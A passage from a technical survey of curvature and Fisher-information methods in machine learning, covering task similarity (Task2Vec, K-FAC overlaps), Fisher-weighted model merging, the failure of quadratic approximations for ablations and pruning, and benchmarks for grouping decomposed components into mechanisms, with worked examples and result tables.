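The distance between tasks A and B is one minus the cosine similarity of F_A/(F_A + F_B) and F_B/(F_A + F_B), where the division is entry by entry. In the three-weight example, these two lists are (0.875, 0.5, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.5, 0.875). Their similarity is 0.45, so the distance is 0.55. Dividing by the sum stops filters with large scores on every task from dominating the comparison.

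Achille and colleagues described 1,460 tasks this way, most of them about recognising species or attributes of clothing. Distances between the species tasks broadly matched biological classification. The clothing tasks within each dataset used the same images and differed only in their labels, so they could be distinguished by their Fisher descriptions but not by the network's average activations. The Fisher descriptions for recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothing were close together.

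They also used the distances to choose which of several specialised image models to reuse for a new task. The table shows the relative increase in error over the best available model.

| How the model was chosen | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet model | +30% | +76% |
| Smallest Task2Vec distance | +43% | +40% |
| Task2Vec distance, favouring models trained on complex tasks | +10% | +29% |

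On the species tasks, choosing the model trained on the most similar task was worse than always using the general model. Similarity was a good guide only after correcting for the complexity of the task each model had learned. The result also depended on the network used to describe the tasks. With VGG-13, an older design, the best figure for the species tasks rose from +10% to +38%.

### Averaging models with Fisher weights

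Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, used Fisher diagonals to combine separately trained models into one. Suppose a weight has the value θ_A in one model and θ_B in the other, with Fisher scores F_A and F_B. If both models count equally, the merged value θ minimises the total predicted damage,

½F_A(θ − θ_A)² + ½F_B(θ − θ_B)².

The solution is a weighted average:

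θ = (F_Aθ_A + F_Bθ_B)/(F_A + F_B).

Model A's share of each merged weight is F_A/(F_A + F_B), the same ratio that Task2Vec uses. Putting the solution back into the formula gives the damage that remains:

½(θ_A − θ_B)² × F_AF_B/(F_A + F_B).

Two tasks conflict over a weight only if both are sensitive to it and they need different values. The Fisher overlap measures only sensitivity, so it can't distinguish weights for which the tasks need the same value from weights over which they conflict.

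For each of three tasks, Matena and Raffel merged five versions of BERT trained on that task. Fisher weighting beat a plain average on all three and did nearly as well as averaging the five models' predictions. It helped less in other experiments. When they merged models to adapt them to scientific text, Fisher weighting scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than the plain average on two tasks and 0.4 points lower on a third, differences no larger than the typical variation between runs. They merged only models with the same starting weights, because Fisher information describes sensitivity close to a model's current weights and may be misleading if the models are far apart.

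*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that the empirical Fisher worked better than the true Fisher for merging models. *Model Merging* (2026) treats Fisher weighting as the standard example of merging by optimisation and describes newer methods that search for good combinations by testing merged models directly.

### Comparing skills in language models

The simplest comparisons use one number per layer. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) averages the empirical Fisher over all the weights in each transformer block, separately for mathematics and for writing code. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, these averages varied substantially between layers. They can help choose which layers to train, but they can't show whether two skills share weights. If half of a layer's weights served only mathematics and the other half only code, the layer could have the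 same average for both skills even though they shared no weights.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, compare directions instead. They compute the two K-FAC factors for each task from 32 examples and keep the top eight eigenvectors of each factor. If the columns of V_A and V_B are the input eigenvectors for two tasks, the input similarity is

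s_V = (sum of the squared entries of V_AᵀV_B)/8.

This score is one if the two sets of eigenvectors span the same space and zero if the spaces are perpendicular. The same calculation on the output-gradient eigenvectors gives s_U. The overall score is the average of these two scores, averaged over layers.

Across 15 language tasks on T5-base, a small language model, pairs of related tasks mostly had similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and unrelated pairs scored below 0.6. Three tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another resembled each other, as did two customer-review tasks. Han and colleagues used the scores to decide when a model learning tasks in sequence should reuse old trainable directions and when it should add new ones. With this method, an 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 76.0% on the 15 tasks without being told when the task changed, compared with 65.9% for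 ordinary sequential training.

The average of the input and output overlaps can greatly overstate how much two tasks share. Each component of the curvature basis pairs an input direction with an output direction, so two tasks share a component only if both directions match. The overlap between the spaces of top components is therefore the product of the two overlaps, s_U × s_V. If the inputs match perfectly but the output gradients are perpendicular, the average is 0.5, even though the tasks share no components. Even an average of 0.6 in one layer means the components overlap by at most 0.36.

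Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, avoids this problem by comparing whole matrices. He treats each Fisher matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity between the two lists. This sounds impossible for a large model, but the sum of the products of matching entries equals

average of (g·g′)²,

where g is the gradient for an example from one task and g′ is the gradient for an example from the other. The calculation therefore needs only dot products between gradients. Squaring discards their sign, so two tasks that push the weights in exactly opposite directions look identical.

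In the output layer, the gradient is determined by the layer's input a and the error e in its outputs, and (g·g′)² equals (a·a′)²(e·e′)². A common shortcut compares the inputs and the errors separately and multiplies the two similarities. Sweeney tested this on artificial tasks with varying numbers of labels in common:

| Labels in common | Exact similarity | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
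| 75% | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The shortcut overestimated the similarity at every level except zero, though here it ranked the levels correctly. Among vision transformers trained on the same datasets from different random seeds, its correlation with the exact similarity was −0.34. For ResNet-50, another type of image classifier, the correlation was 0.98.

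Ignoring the links between layers also distorts the comparison. Sweeney compared school and university subjects in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using a sample of its weights. Ignoring the links changed the similarity between two subjects by 0.33 on average, on a scale from zero to one.

### What the labels contribute

Sweeney also compared tasks with identical prompts but different answer words. In one version, the model had to answer yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No", and in another with "True" or "False". Training on one version helped with some of the others much more than with the rest. Fisher similarity in the output layer identified the best version to train on 67% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The layer's inputs were the same in every version, so comparing them alone could not distinguish the versions. On 100 collections of ordinary text, comparing the inputs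 alone worked as well as the full comparison. Both were right 46% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

The experiment with answer words works only with the empirical Fisher, which Sweeney used. Identical prompts produce identical predictions, so with the true Fisher the overlap between any two versions would be exactly one. Task2Vec uses the true Fisher but can still distinguish tasks with the same images, because its output layer is retrained on each task's labels.

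The true Fisher is the right choice for finding which weights the model's present behaviour depends on. The empirical Fisher describes the gradients that the correct answers would produce in training, so it may be better for predicting whether training on one task will help with another.

### Why a high overlap can mislead

A task's Fisher matrix is smaller overall when the model is more confident. Achille and colleagues found that tasks with larger Fisher scores also tended to have higher test errors. Comparing raw scores could therefore make a difficult task seem to use more of the network than an easy one, just because the model is less certain about it.

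Dividing by the trace removes this difference between tasks, but within each task, uncertain examples still count for more than confident ones. If a two-class model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on half of a task's examples and 0.6 on the other half, the uncertain half contributes 96% of the trace, other things being equal. The overlap then mostly compares the weights used on examples where the model is uncertain.

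Normalisation can also change which tasks look most alike. Task C has scores of (0.25, 0, 0.75) on the three weights from the earlier example. The last two columns show the same comparisons after a rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged but multiplies the first weight's score by 100 on every task.

| Similarity measure | A and B | A and C | A and B, rescaled | A and C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
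| Fisher overlap | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of the diagonals | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task2Vec similarity | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The Fisher overlap ranks B as closer to A before the rescaling and C as closer afterwards. Task2Vec's similarity doesn't change, because the factor of 100 cancels in each ratio. Multiplying all of one task's scores by the same number changes Task2Vec's similarity but not the other two measures. For example, multiplying task A's scores by ten raises its Task2Vec similarity to B from 0.45 to 0.55.

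The diagonal also hides how tasks combine their weights. Suppose task A depends only on the sum of two weights and task B only on their difference. After normalisation, their Fisher matrices are

| | Task A, weight 1 | Task A, weight 2 | Task B, weight 1 | Task B, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Weight 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose task A depends only on the sum of two weights and task B only on their difference. Scaled to unit trace, both Fisher matrices have the diagonal (0.5, 0.5), so the diagonal overlap is one. The product of the full matrices is zero, so the true overlap is zero. Dropping the off-diagonal entries can raise the Fisher overlap but never lower it. A low diagonal overlap is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend on different directions, but a high one is very weak evidence that they share directions.

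Even a high overlap between full matrices shows only that both tasks are sensitive to the same weight changes. Any two tasks written in English need weights that process common words and grammar, so mathematics and history questions could overlap a great deal even if the model uses no common method of reasoning to answer them. One weight direction can also affect two mechanisms that are active on different inputs.

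### Controls for a task comparison

An overlap is easier to interpret next to the highest value the data could have produced. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by splitting one task's examples into two random halves and comparing them as if they were separate tasks. Han and colleagues did this with two independent samples from each task, and most tasks resembled their own second sample much more than they resembled other tasks. This difference shrank when they used very few examples.

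Sampling noise alone can lower the ceiling considerably. If the gradients for different weights are independent and normally distributed, two estimates of the same Fisher diagonal overlap by only about 0.64 when each uses one example. They overlap by 0.95 when each uses ten. Real gradients are often more uneven, so the estimates require more data. The two halves should each be as large as the samples used to compare different tasks, or the ceiling will be too low.

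The comparison also needs a floor. One way to get it is to shuffle one task's scores among the weights of each layer and recompute the overlap. For n weights, the average result is

(Σ√pᵢ)(Σ√qᵢ)/n.

For tasks A and B in the three-weight example, the overlap expected by chance is 0.85. Their actual overlap of 0.73 is lower, although on its own it looked like evidence of sharing.

Shuffling the words within each example and recomputing the Fisher matrices accounts for what all text has in common, which shuffling the scores doesn't. It keeps each task's vocabulary and the length of its examples but removes most of what defines the task. If the shuffled versions overlap as much as the originals, the overlap probably comes from vocabulary or formatting. With the empirical Fisher, shuffling the labels between examples gives another baseline, because it keeps the inputs intact but breaks their connection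 to the correct answers.

Ablation can then test whether the tasks really depend on the weights they appear to share. The investigator deletes several sets of weights of equal size, one at a time, and measures both tasks along with an unrelated third one. If the sharing is real and specific to the two tasks, the results should look like this:

| Weights deleted | Task A | Task B | Unrelated task |
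|---|---|---|---|
| High scores on A and B | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| High scores on A only | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| High scores on B only | Little change | Worse | Little change |
| Random weights of similar size from the same layers | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If the first deletion also harms the unrelated task, the weights probably support something more general, such as reading the prompt. Saliency is a better guide than the Fisher score alone for choosing which weights to delete.

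Deleting individual weights can still make separate tasks look connected. In the example with the sum and the difference, suppose the two weights are 2 and 1. Deleting both reduces the sum from 3 to 0 and the difference from 1 to 0, which harms both tasks. Removing only the weights' component along (1, 1)/√2 leaves them at 0.5 and −0.5. Their sum is now 0 but their difference is still 1, so task A fails and task B is unaffected.

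## When the quadratic approximation fails at the size of an ablation

Curvature describes the effect of a very small change to the weights, while an ablation sets a whole weight, attention head or direction to zero. The quadratic approximation can be accurate for the small change and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the damage from the ablation.

### Errors in both directions

In the two-weight network with output uv and target 1, deleting both weights from (1, 1) raises the loss to ½, but the quadratic approximation predicts 2. To first order, deleting either weight lowers the output by 1, so the approximation treats deleting both as lowering it by 2, from 1 to −1. The output actually falls only to 0, because once one weight is zero, deleting the other changes nothing.

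The opposite error occurs along the flat direction, as when Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a weight from this network. The quadratic approximation predicts that moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0) leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss actually rises by ½. The loss is ½t⁴ after a fraction t of the move, so it is only 0.00005 after a tenth of the distance and 10,000 times larger at the end. An experimenter who tried only small steps would therefore conclude that the direction was harmless.

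### Bounding the error

Let φ(t) be the loss after a fraction t of an ablation δ. If the third derivative of φ never exceeds M in absolute value between t = 0 and t = 1, integrating it three times shows that the quadratic prediction is off by at most M/6. M grows with the cube of the step's length, so the bound is

|error| ≤ (L₃/6)‖δ‖³,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and L₃ is the largest absolute third derivative per unit of distance anywhere on the line from the old weights to the new ones. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on storing language models in fewer bits, gives the bound in this form.

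For deleting both weights, φ(t) = 2t² − 2t³ + ½t⁴. Its third derivative, 12t − 12, is at most 12 in absolute value for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, so the quadratic approximation's error is at most 2. The actual error is 1.5. For the flat direction, the third derivative is 12t, which also gives a bound of 2, while the actual error is ½. This third derivative is zero at the trained weights, so measuring it only there would have wrongly given an error bound of zero.

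The bound also shows which ablations to trust. If κ is the curvature along δ, the predicted rise in loss is ½κ‖δ‖², and dividing the bound by this prediction gives

relative error ≤ L₃‖δ‖/(3κ).

For the same L₃, the bound allows a longer step along a steep direction than along a nearly flat one. Along an exactly flat direction, it does not limit the relative error at any step size, so predictions are least certain for flat directions, which look safest to delete.

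*Astro* (2026), another compression paper, defines a spherical "safe zone" within the flat directions. If no curvature there exceeds γ, a change shorter than √(2ε/γ) has a predicted effect on the loss of at most ε. This bound holds only under the quadratic model, and the zone grows without limit as γ approaches zero. In the two-weight network, the zone would include (2, 0). With the cubic bound, a step in an exactly flat direction is safe only up to a length of (6ε/L₃)^⅓.

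Besides the cubic term for higher derivatives, the full error bound in *BARQ* includes a term for any gradient that the prediction ignored and another for using an approximate curvature matrix, such as a diagonal or K-FAC approximation. Taking smaller steps reduces only the cubic term relative to the prediction. The matrix error stays the same percentage of the prediction, and the gradient term becomes relatively larger because it shrinks more slowly.

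*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) derives a similar bound for replacing a neuron's activation with a constant. In a ReLU network, this bound grows with the cube of the product of the later layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch its input. If ten of those layers can each double the length of a signal, they multiply the bound by 2³⁰, about a billion. This is a worst case, but it suggests the approximation is safer for late layers than for early ones. The bound applies only if the change doesn't switch any ReLU on or off.

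Replacing a neuron's activation with its average is a smaller step than setting it to zero. Suppose the activation is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest. Setting it to zero gives an average cubed change of 36, while replacing it with 3 gives 1, so the error bound is 36 times smaller.

Deleting a singular component of a weight matrix moves the weights by a distance equal to its singular value. Asante, Chang and Li (2026), in *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, bound the quadratic approximation's error in the resulting change in loss by a constant times the cube of the singular value. With equal curvature and the same constant, a component with ten times the singular value has 100 times the predicted change in loss but 1,000 times the possible error.

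### What causes the errors in real networks

With a squared behavioural loss, the quadratic prediction is exact for an ablation of any size if the outputs change linearly as the ablation proceeds. Several common features of neural networks make the outputs change nonlinearly.

Networks multiply weights across layers, so the effect of deleting one weight can depend on which others are deleted. Suppose an output is the product of ten weights that all equal 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target of 1. Deleting one weight raises the loss by ½, as the quadratic approximation predicts. Deleting all ten also raises it by ½, but the approximation predicts 50. The approximation is therefore less reliable for ablating several components together than for ablating one, even if its prediction for each component alone is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context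 Updating?* (2026), which deletes sets of weights chosen by their individual first-order scores, notes that adding up such scores leaves out these interactions.

An activation function can make a weight's derivatives zero even when deleting the weight would change the output. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 through one weight and −1.5 through another. The total is negative, so the neuron outputs zero, and its derivatives of every order with respect to those weights are zero. Deleting the second weight makes the neuron output 1. No Taylor approximation at the original weights could predict this change, however many terms it included.

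Softmax can make the quadratic approximation underestimate or overestimate the KL divergence caused by an ablation. Suppose a two-class model gives its answer a probability of 99.3%, which corresponds to a logit of 5, and an ablation reduces the logit to 0. The curvature of the KL divergence is tiny at such high confidence, so the predicted divergence is 0.083. The real divergence is 0.653, about eight times as large. If the ablation instead moves a model that gives both classes equal probability from a logit of 0 to 5, the predicted divergence is 3.13 and the real divergence is 1.81.

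Some components act as backups that become active only when another component fails. Suppose a main component contributes 1.2 to an output, and a backup keeps the output from falling below 1. Curvature at the trained weights predicts that deleting the main component will raise the loss by 0.72, but the actual increase is 0.02. This gap is only partly a failure of curvature, because the network does use the main component and the ablation hides this when the backup takes over.

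The gradient may also be nonzero. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues list three reasons: training may have stopped short of a minimum, the loss used for pruning may differ from the training loss, and pruning in several steps moves the weights away from the minimum. Interpretability researchers often face the second case because they measure an ablation's effect on one narrow task. The behavioural loss has zero gradient at the original network's weights.

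In the two-weight network at (1.1, 1), the output is slightly too high, so shrinking u by 10% lowers the loss by 0.005. Without the gradient term, the quadratic approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.006.

A small average gradient can also hide large effects on single tokens. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out that the average is near zero in a trained language model because the gradients of different tokens cancel.

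Recent papers differ on whether compression methods can ignore the gradient. *D^2Prune* (2026), a pruning method for language models, drops the gradient and every term above second order. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) argues that compression creates a gradient, because many methods round a layer one column at a time and keep adjusting the remaining columns. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the first-order correction was large enough to matter.

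### Pruning in one step or in many

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested how much step size matters. They trained a small fully connected network to classify handwritten digits and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They then deleted 98.85% of the weights in the first network and 95.6% in the other two, using between one and 140 steps and recomputing the scores after each step without retraining.

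One study compared magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage with two scores that use the gradient. For a weight w with gradient g, the linear score is |gw| and the quadratic score is |−gw + ½Gw²|. Here G is the weight's diagonal entry in the Gauss-Newton matrix, which the study also used for Optimal Brain Damage.

Optimal Brain Damage diverged on all five random seeds when applied in a single step. Taking more steps greatly reduced the damage for every score except magnitude, whose ranking doesn't depend on the number of steps. The table shows the change in training loss after 140 steps, with the best size penalty for each score.

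| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The size penalty adds ½λw² to each score, which discourages deleting large weights. It helped mainly on CIFAR-10. VGG11 has 9.7 million weights, so even pruning in 140 steps deletes an average of 66,000 weights per step.

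Optimal Brain Damage did worse than the quadratic score on two of the networks, probably because it ignores the gradient that appears once pruning begins. This can cause a large error, as it does in the two-weight network. If we shrink both weights to zero in four equal steps, recomputing the derivatives each time, the predicted changes in loss add up to 0.57 with the gradient included and 0.10 without it. The real change is 0.5. With more steps, the total that includes the gradient approaches 0.5, while the total without it approaches zero.

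The linear score did as well as the quadratic one on the CIFAR-10 networks, within the variation between seeds. On digits, the quadratic score was better by 0.12, about three times the larger standard deviation. The experiment used only diagonal curvature, so it doesn't show that a linear score would match the full Hessian. Laurent and colleagues measured the damage each score led to, rather than how accurately it predicted that damage.

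Preserving the loss during pruning did not reliably produce better networks after fine-tuning. On VGG11, pruning by the quadratic score raised the validation error by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 56.2 for pruning by magnitude. After fine-tuning, the network pruned by the quadratic score had an error 0.1 points lower than the original network's, and the one pruned by magnitude had an error 0.2 points higher. The rank correlation between the initial change in loss and the final change in error was 0.67 for the digits network but 0.27 and 0.20 for the other two. Performance after fine-tuning matters to engineers who want a small, accurate model, but less to someone studying the original network.

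Recomputing scores helped Asiaee too. He replaced half of the 256 neurons in one layer of an image classifier with constants, then compared the reduced network with the original while swapping internal activations between inputs. Choosing the neurons in two rounds and recomputing the scores between them, instead of choosing all of them at once, lowered the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions from 0.710 to 0.597. Neurons in this layer interacted strongly. In random groups of 32, off-diagonal entries made up about 72% of the sum of squared entries in the curvature matrix.

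### Predictions and measurements in language models

A curvature score can work on one language model and fail on another. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues deleted individual weights from a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, using Kronecker factors to score the weights. Before deletion, OPT had a perplexity of 10.86 and Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5.12.

| Weights kept | OPT, magnitude | OPT, Kronecker score in one step | OPT, five steps with compensation | Llama 2, magnitude | Llama 2, Kronecker score in one step |
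|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.88 | 36.89 | 10.86 | 5.18 | 5.13 |
| 80% | 11.26 | 39,928 | 10.87 | 5.37 | 5.19 |
| 70% | 12.22 | 19,506 | 10.82 | 6.03 | 5.60 |

On OPT, pruning in one step by the curvature score destroyed the model at a level of pruning where magnitude pruning did little damage. The five-step version avoided this collapse, but it also adjusted the remaining weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size. Errors in the estimated curvature could also have contributed to the collapse.

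Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared predicted and measured losses. They trained language models of 60 million weights on 12 to 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on computer code, and measured the loss on ordinary text. They predicted this loss from the curvature along each fine-tuning update, without the gradient term. The prediction was close for small fine-tuning learning rates and usually too high for large ones. It was less accurate after longer pretraining, and more accurate for models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks weights whose loss stays low under small disturbances.

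Watts and colleagues treat the quadratic prediction as a rough upper limit on forgetting, which would be unsafe for updates restricted to flat directions. In the *CurvDelta* experiments, the measured KL divergence was thousands of times larger than the prediction. The results probably differ because unrestricted fine-tuning moves partly along steep directions, which makes the quadratic term large. Once those directions are removed, the quadratic term is so small that almost any neglected effect exceeds it. Fine-tuning updates are also not ablations, so neither result gives a safe size for deleting a component.

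In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to an ablation, but on activations instead of weights. For one token and one layer at a time, they shrank the residual stream (the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to) by a fraction ε and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. A first-order approximation predicts a drop proportional to ε. On eight worked mathematics problems in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median measurement stayed within about 10% of the prediction.

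That is encouraging, but a median can hide large individual errors. The test also included only the quarter of cases in which full removal had the largest effect, so it missed any case where the approximation predicted a large effect and removal had little. The approximation did less well at ranking. When Zhao and colleagues used it to select the 30% of tokens whose removal would do the most damage, 72% of the selected tokens matched those selected by exact removal, compared with 30% by chance.

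### Scaling an ablation from 0 to 1

An investigator can run a similar check on any ablation of weights:

1. Choose the loss and the inputs, and write the ablation as a weight change δ. To delete a component, δ is minus that component.
2. Compute the gradient and one Hessian-vector product, which give gᵀδ and δᵀHδ. The prediction for a fraction t of the ablation is t gᵀδ + ½t² δᵀHδ.
3. Set the weights to w + tδ for about ten values of t between 0.01 and 1, and measure the change in loss each time on the same inputs.
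4. Plot the predicted and measured changes against t, using logarithmic scales where both are positive.
5. Report the ratio of measured to predicted change at t = 1, and the smallest t at which the ratio leaves a range chosen in advance, such as 0.8 to 1.25.

The results for the two-weight network are:

| t | Delete both: predicted | Delete both: measured | Ratio | Flat direction: predicted | Flat direction: measured |
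|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

When both weights are deleted, the ratio falls below 0.8 at t ≈ 0.21, so the approximation is good for only about the first fifth of the ablation. The ratio is not meaningful in the flat direction, so the investigator should report the measured loss itself. On a log-log plot, this loss has a slope of 4, while the loss in an ordinary curved direction starts with a slope of 2.

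How the ratio behaves as t shrinks helps identify the cause of the error. If the ratio approaches 1, the derivatives are right and the error comes from the step size. If it settles at another value, the curvature matrix is probably wrong, as can happen with K-FAC or a diagonal approximation. If its absolute value keeps growing, the prediction probably omits the gradient term. Rounding error can produce any of these patterns when the change in loss is very small, so the smallest steps need high numerical precision.

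The check tests the predicted size of an effect, but some uses need only a ranking of directions. That ranking can still be useful when the quadratic approximation predicts the loss poorly. For example, removing flat components from OLMo-2 suppressed memorised text even though the removal was a large step.

### Choosing a remedy

The available remedies fix different errors, and their costs vary widely.

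| Remedy | Cost | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repeated steps | One new set of derivatives per step | Curvature that changes along the way, if the gradient is included | Errors in the curvature matrix |
| Size penalty on the scores | Almost nothing | Some choices of overly large deletions | Inaccurate predictions |
| Gradients averaged along a path | One gradient per point, often ten or more | Higher derivatives and a nonzero starting gradient | Credit that depends on the path |
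| Sampling at a finite radius | Often thousands of gradients | Flat directions that curve further out | The cost of a particular ablation |
| Direct ablation | One forward pass over the data per ablation | Every approximation error for that ablation | Backups and untested combinations |

A size penalty only changes which deletions are chosen. If λ is very large, the ranking becomes the same as in magnitude pruning. Rescaling the weights can also change the ranking.

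Averaging gradients works because the change in loss exactly equals the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times its average gradient along the path. When both weights of the two-weight network shrink together, each weight's share is ¼, and the shares add up to the correct ½. Averaging four evenly spaced gradients gives a total of 0.516. If we instead delete u first and then v, u's share is the whole ½ and v's is zero. The total is the same for both paths, and direct ablation finds it with less computation, so path averaging is useful mainly for dividing an effect among weights.

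The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of weights with nearly the trained loss grows as we tolerate a higher loss. An ordinary curved direction adds ½ to the coefficient, a direction along which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance adds ¼, and a direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing. The last two both have zero curvature at the trained weights, so the Hessian can't distinguish them. Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones with many noisy gradient steps and averaging the loss.

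This average can still miss the damage from a straight-line deletion. In the two-weight network, the sampler can follow the curve of minima, so the coefficient is ½ and the flat direction contributes nothing to it. But moving straight along that direction to (2, 0) raises the loss to ½.

Direct ablation is the most reliable way to measure how much a particular deletion changes the loss, and parameter decomposition methods have moved from gradients towards ablations. But ablation takes a lot of compute when there are many candidates. Testing 1,000 components takes 1,000 passes over the data, and testing every pair takes another 499,500.

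Curvature scores can narrow the list of components to ablate, but an investigator who ablates only the highest-scoring ones will miss low-scoring components whose importance the scores underestimate. The ablations should therefore include a random sample of low-scoring components, deleted both one at a time and in groups.

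## Testing curvature methods against known mechanisms

Ablation can show that a network depends on a set of weights, but not that the set is a distinct mechanism. Suppose a network has two mechanisms with equal curvature, one sensitive to the weight direction (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 span the same plane. Keeping that plane and pruning everything else gives the same loss whichever pair is used to define it, although only the first pair separates the mechanisms.

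Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each input has its own small, made-up set of weights that gives the right output on that input alone. Together, these sets would reproduce the network's behaviour on all the data, but they would form a lookup table with no relation to how the network works.

Curvature methods can be tested directly only on networks whose mechanisms are known. One of the simplest is a toy model of superposition, which compresses five inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Few inputs are active at once, and each column of the weight matrix matters only when its input is active, so each column is a candidate for a mechanism. A harder toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function has to share neurons with others.

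### Grouping components by ten measures

Mayner used 20 published toy networks of the harder kind, with one to three layers. Other researchers had already split their weight matrices into rank-one components, using stochastic parameter decomposition for 15 networks and adversarial parameter decomposition for five. Both methods estimate a component's causal importance for each input, from 0 if the component is unnecessary to 1 if it is necessary. Mayner had to group the components into mechanisms.

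Mayner compared ten measures of similarity between components. Coactivation measures how often two components are important for the same inputs. Fisher cosine compares their effects on the network's outputs, and full K-FAC also accounts for the layer's inputs. He predicted in advance that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation and at least match K-FAC.

He scored each grouping by the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of components. Let S be the number of pairs that both the proposed and the true grouping put together, E the number expected by chance for groups of those sizes, and M the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together. Then

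ARI = (S − E)/(M − E).

Suppose six components form three true pairs, and a method gets one pair right and mixes up the other two. The true grouping and the method's grouping each contain three of the 15 possible pairs, so S = 1, E = 3 × 3/15 = 0.6 and M = 3. The index is 0.4/2.4 ≈ 0.17, although the method got a third of the pairs right.

Mayner also scored each measure before any grouping by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher similarity to a random pair from the same mechanism than to a random pair from different mechanisms. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

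| Measure of similarity | Adjusted Rand index | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation, continuous | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, importance above 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, importance above 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Tangent-field | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Hellinger | −0.01 | 0.71 |
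| Control that ignores direction | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Fisher cosine did no better than the shuffled control. Its AUC was below 0.5, so components of the same mechanism tended to have slightly lower similarity scores than components of different mechanisms.

K-FAC was good at telling whether two components came from the same mechanism, but poor at clustering components by mechanism. This can happen because pairs from different mechanisms far outnumber pairs from the same one. If 100 mechanisms have two components each, every component has one correct match and 198 incorrect ones. With an AUC of 0.94, about 12 of the incorrect matches will on average look more similar to it than the correct one does, so a clustering method will usually group it with the wrong component.

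K-FAC's scores also differed greatly between the two decomposition methods. It scored 0.80 on the five networks decomposed by the adversarial method, so its overall average implies a mean of about 0.06 on the other 15. Coactivation scored at least 0.97 in every family of networks. For the adversarial family, Mayner excluded all ten output matrices because their components failed a quality check, so those scores cover only input matrices.

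These networks suit coactivation unusually well. The correct labels group components from different layers if they serve the same input feature, and only a few features are active at a time, so components with the same label are needed on nearly the same inputs. Each method also received the correct number of groups, which an investigator would not normally know.

The experiment tests how to group known components. It doesn't test whether Hessian eigenvectors or the curvature basis would have found them. Coactivation also uses importance values learned during the decomposition, and training those values took many ablations.

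### When coactivation has nothing to offer

Fisher cosine did better on a second benchmark, in which Mayner planted the correct grouping in 27 artificial decompositions. It scored 0.36 and K-FAC scored 0.31, while both versions of coactivation scored about zero. But coactivation's AUC was only 0.47, so the learned importance values carried no useful signal. Mayner had required a baseline to reach 0.60 before counting a win over it, and he treats this result as a diagnostic for one set-up.

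He also built cases in which two mechanisms respond to independent triggers but have the same effect on the output. In these cases, coactivation beat Fisher cosine by 0.48, because similar effects don't indicate when each mechanism is active. When the triggers were partly correlated, its lead fell to 0.22. Over the full range of constructed cases, Fisher cosine led by 0.16, but the 95% interval was −0.03 to 0.34.

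Mayner then tested the groupings on the 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so he measured how well each grouping compressed its behaviour. He varied how much of the model was left switched on, one group at a time, and computed the area under the curve of KL divergence from the original predictions, where a smaller area is better. He had planned to split the validation and test data by document, but the stored text had no document labels, so he amended the protocol to split by sequence.

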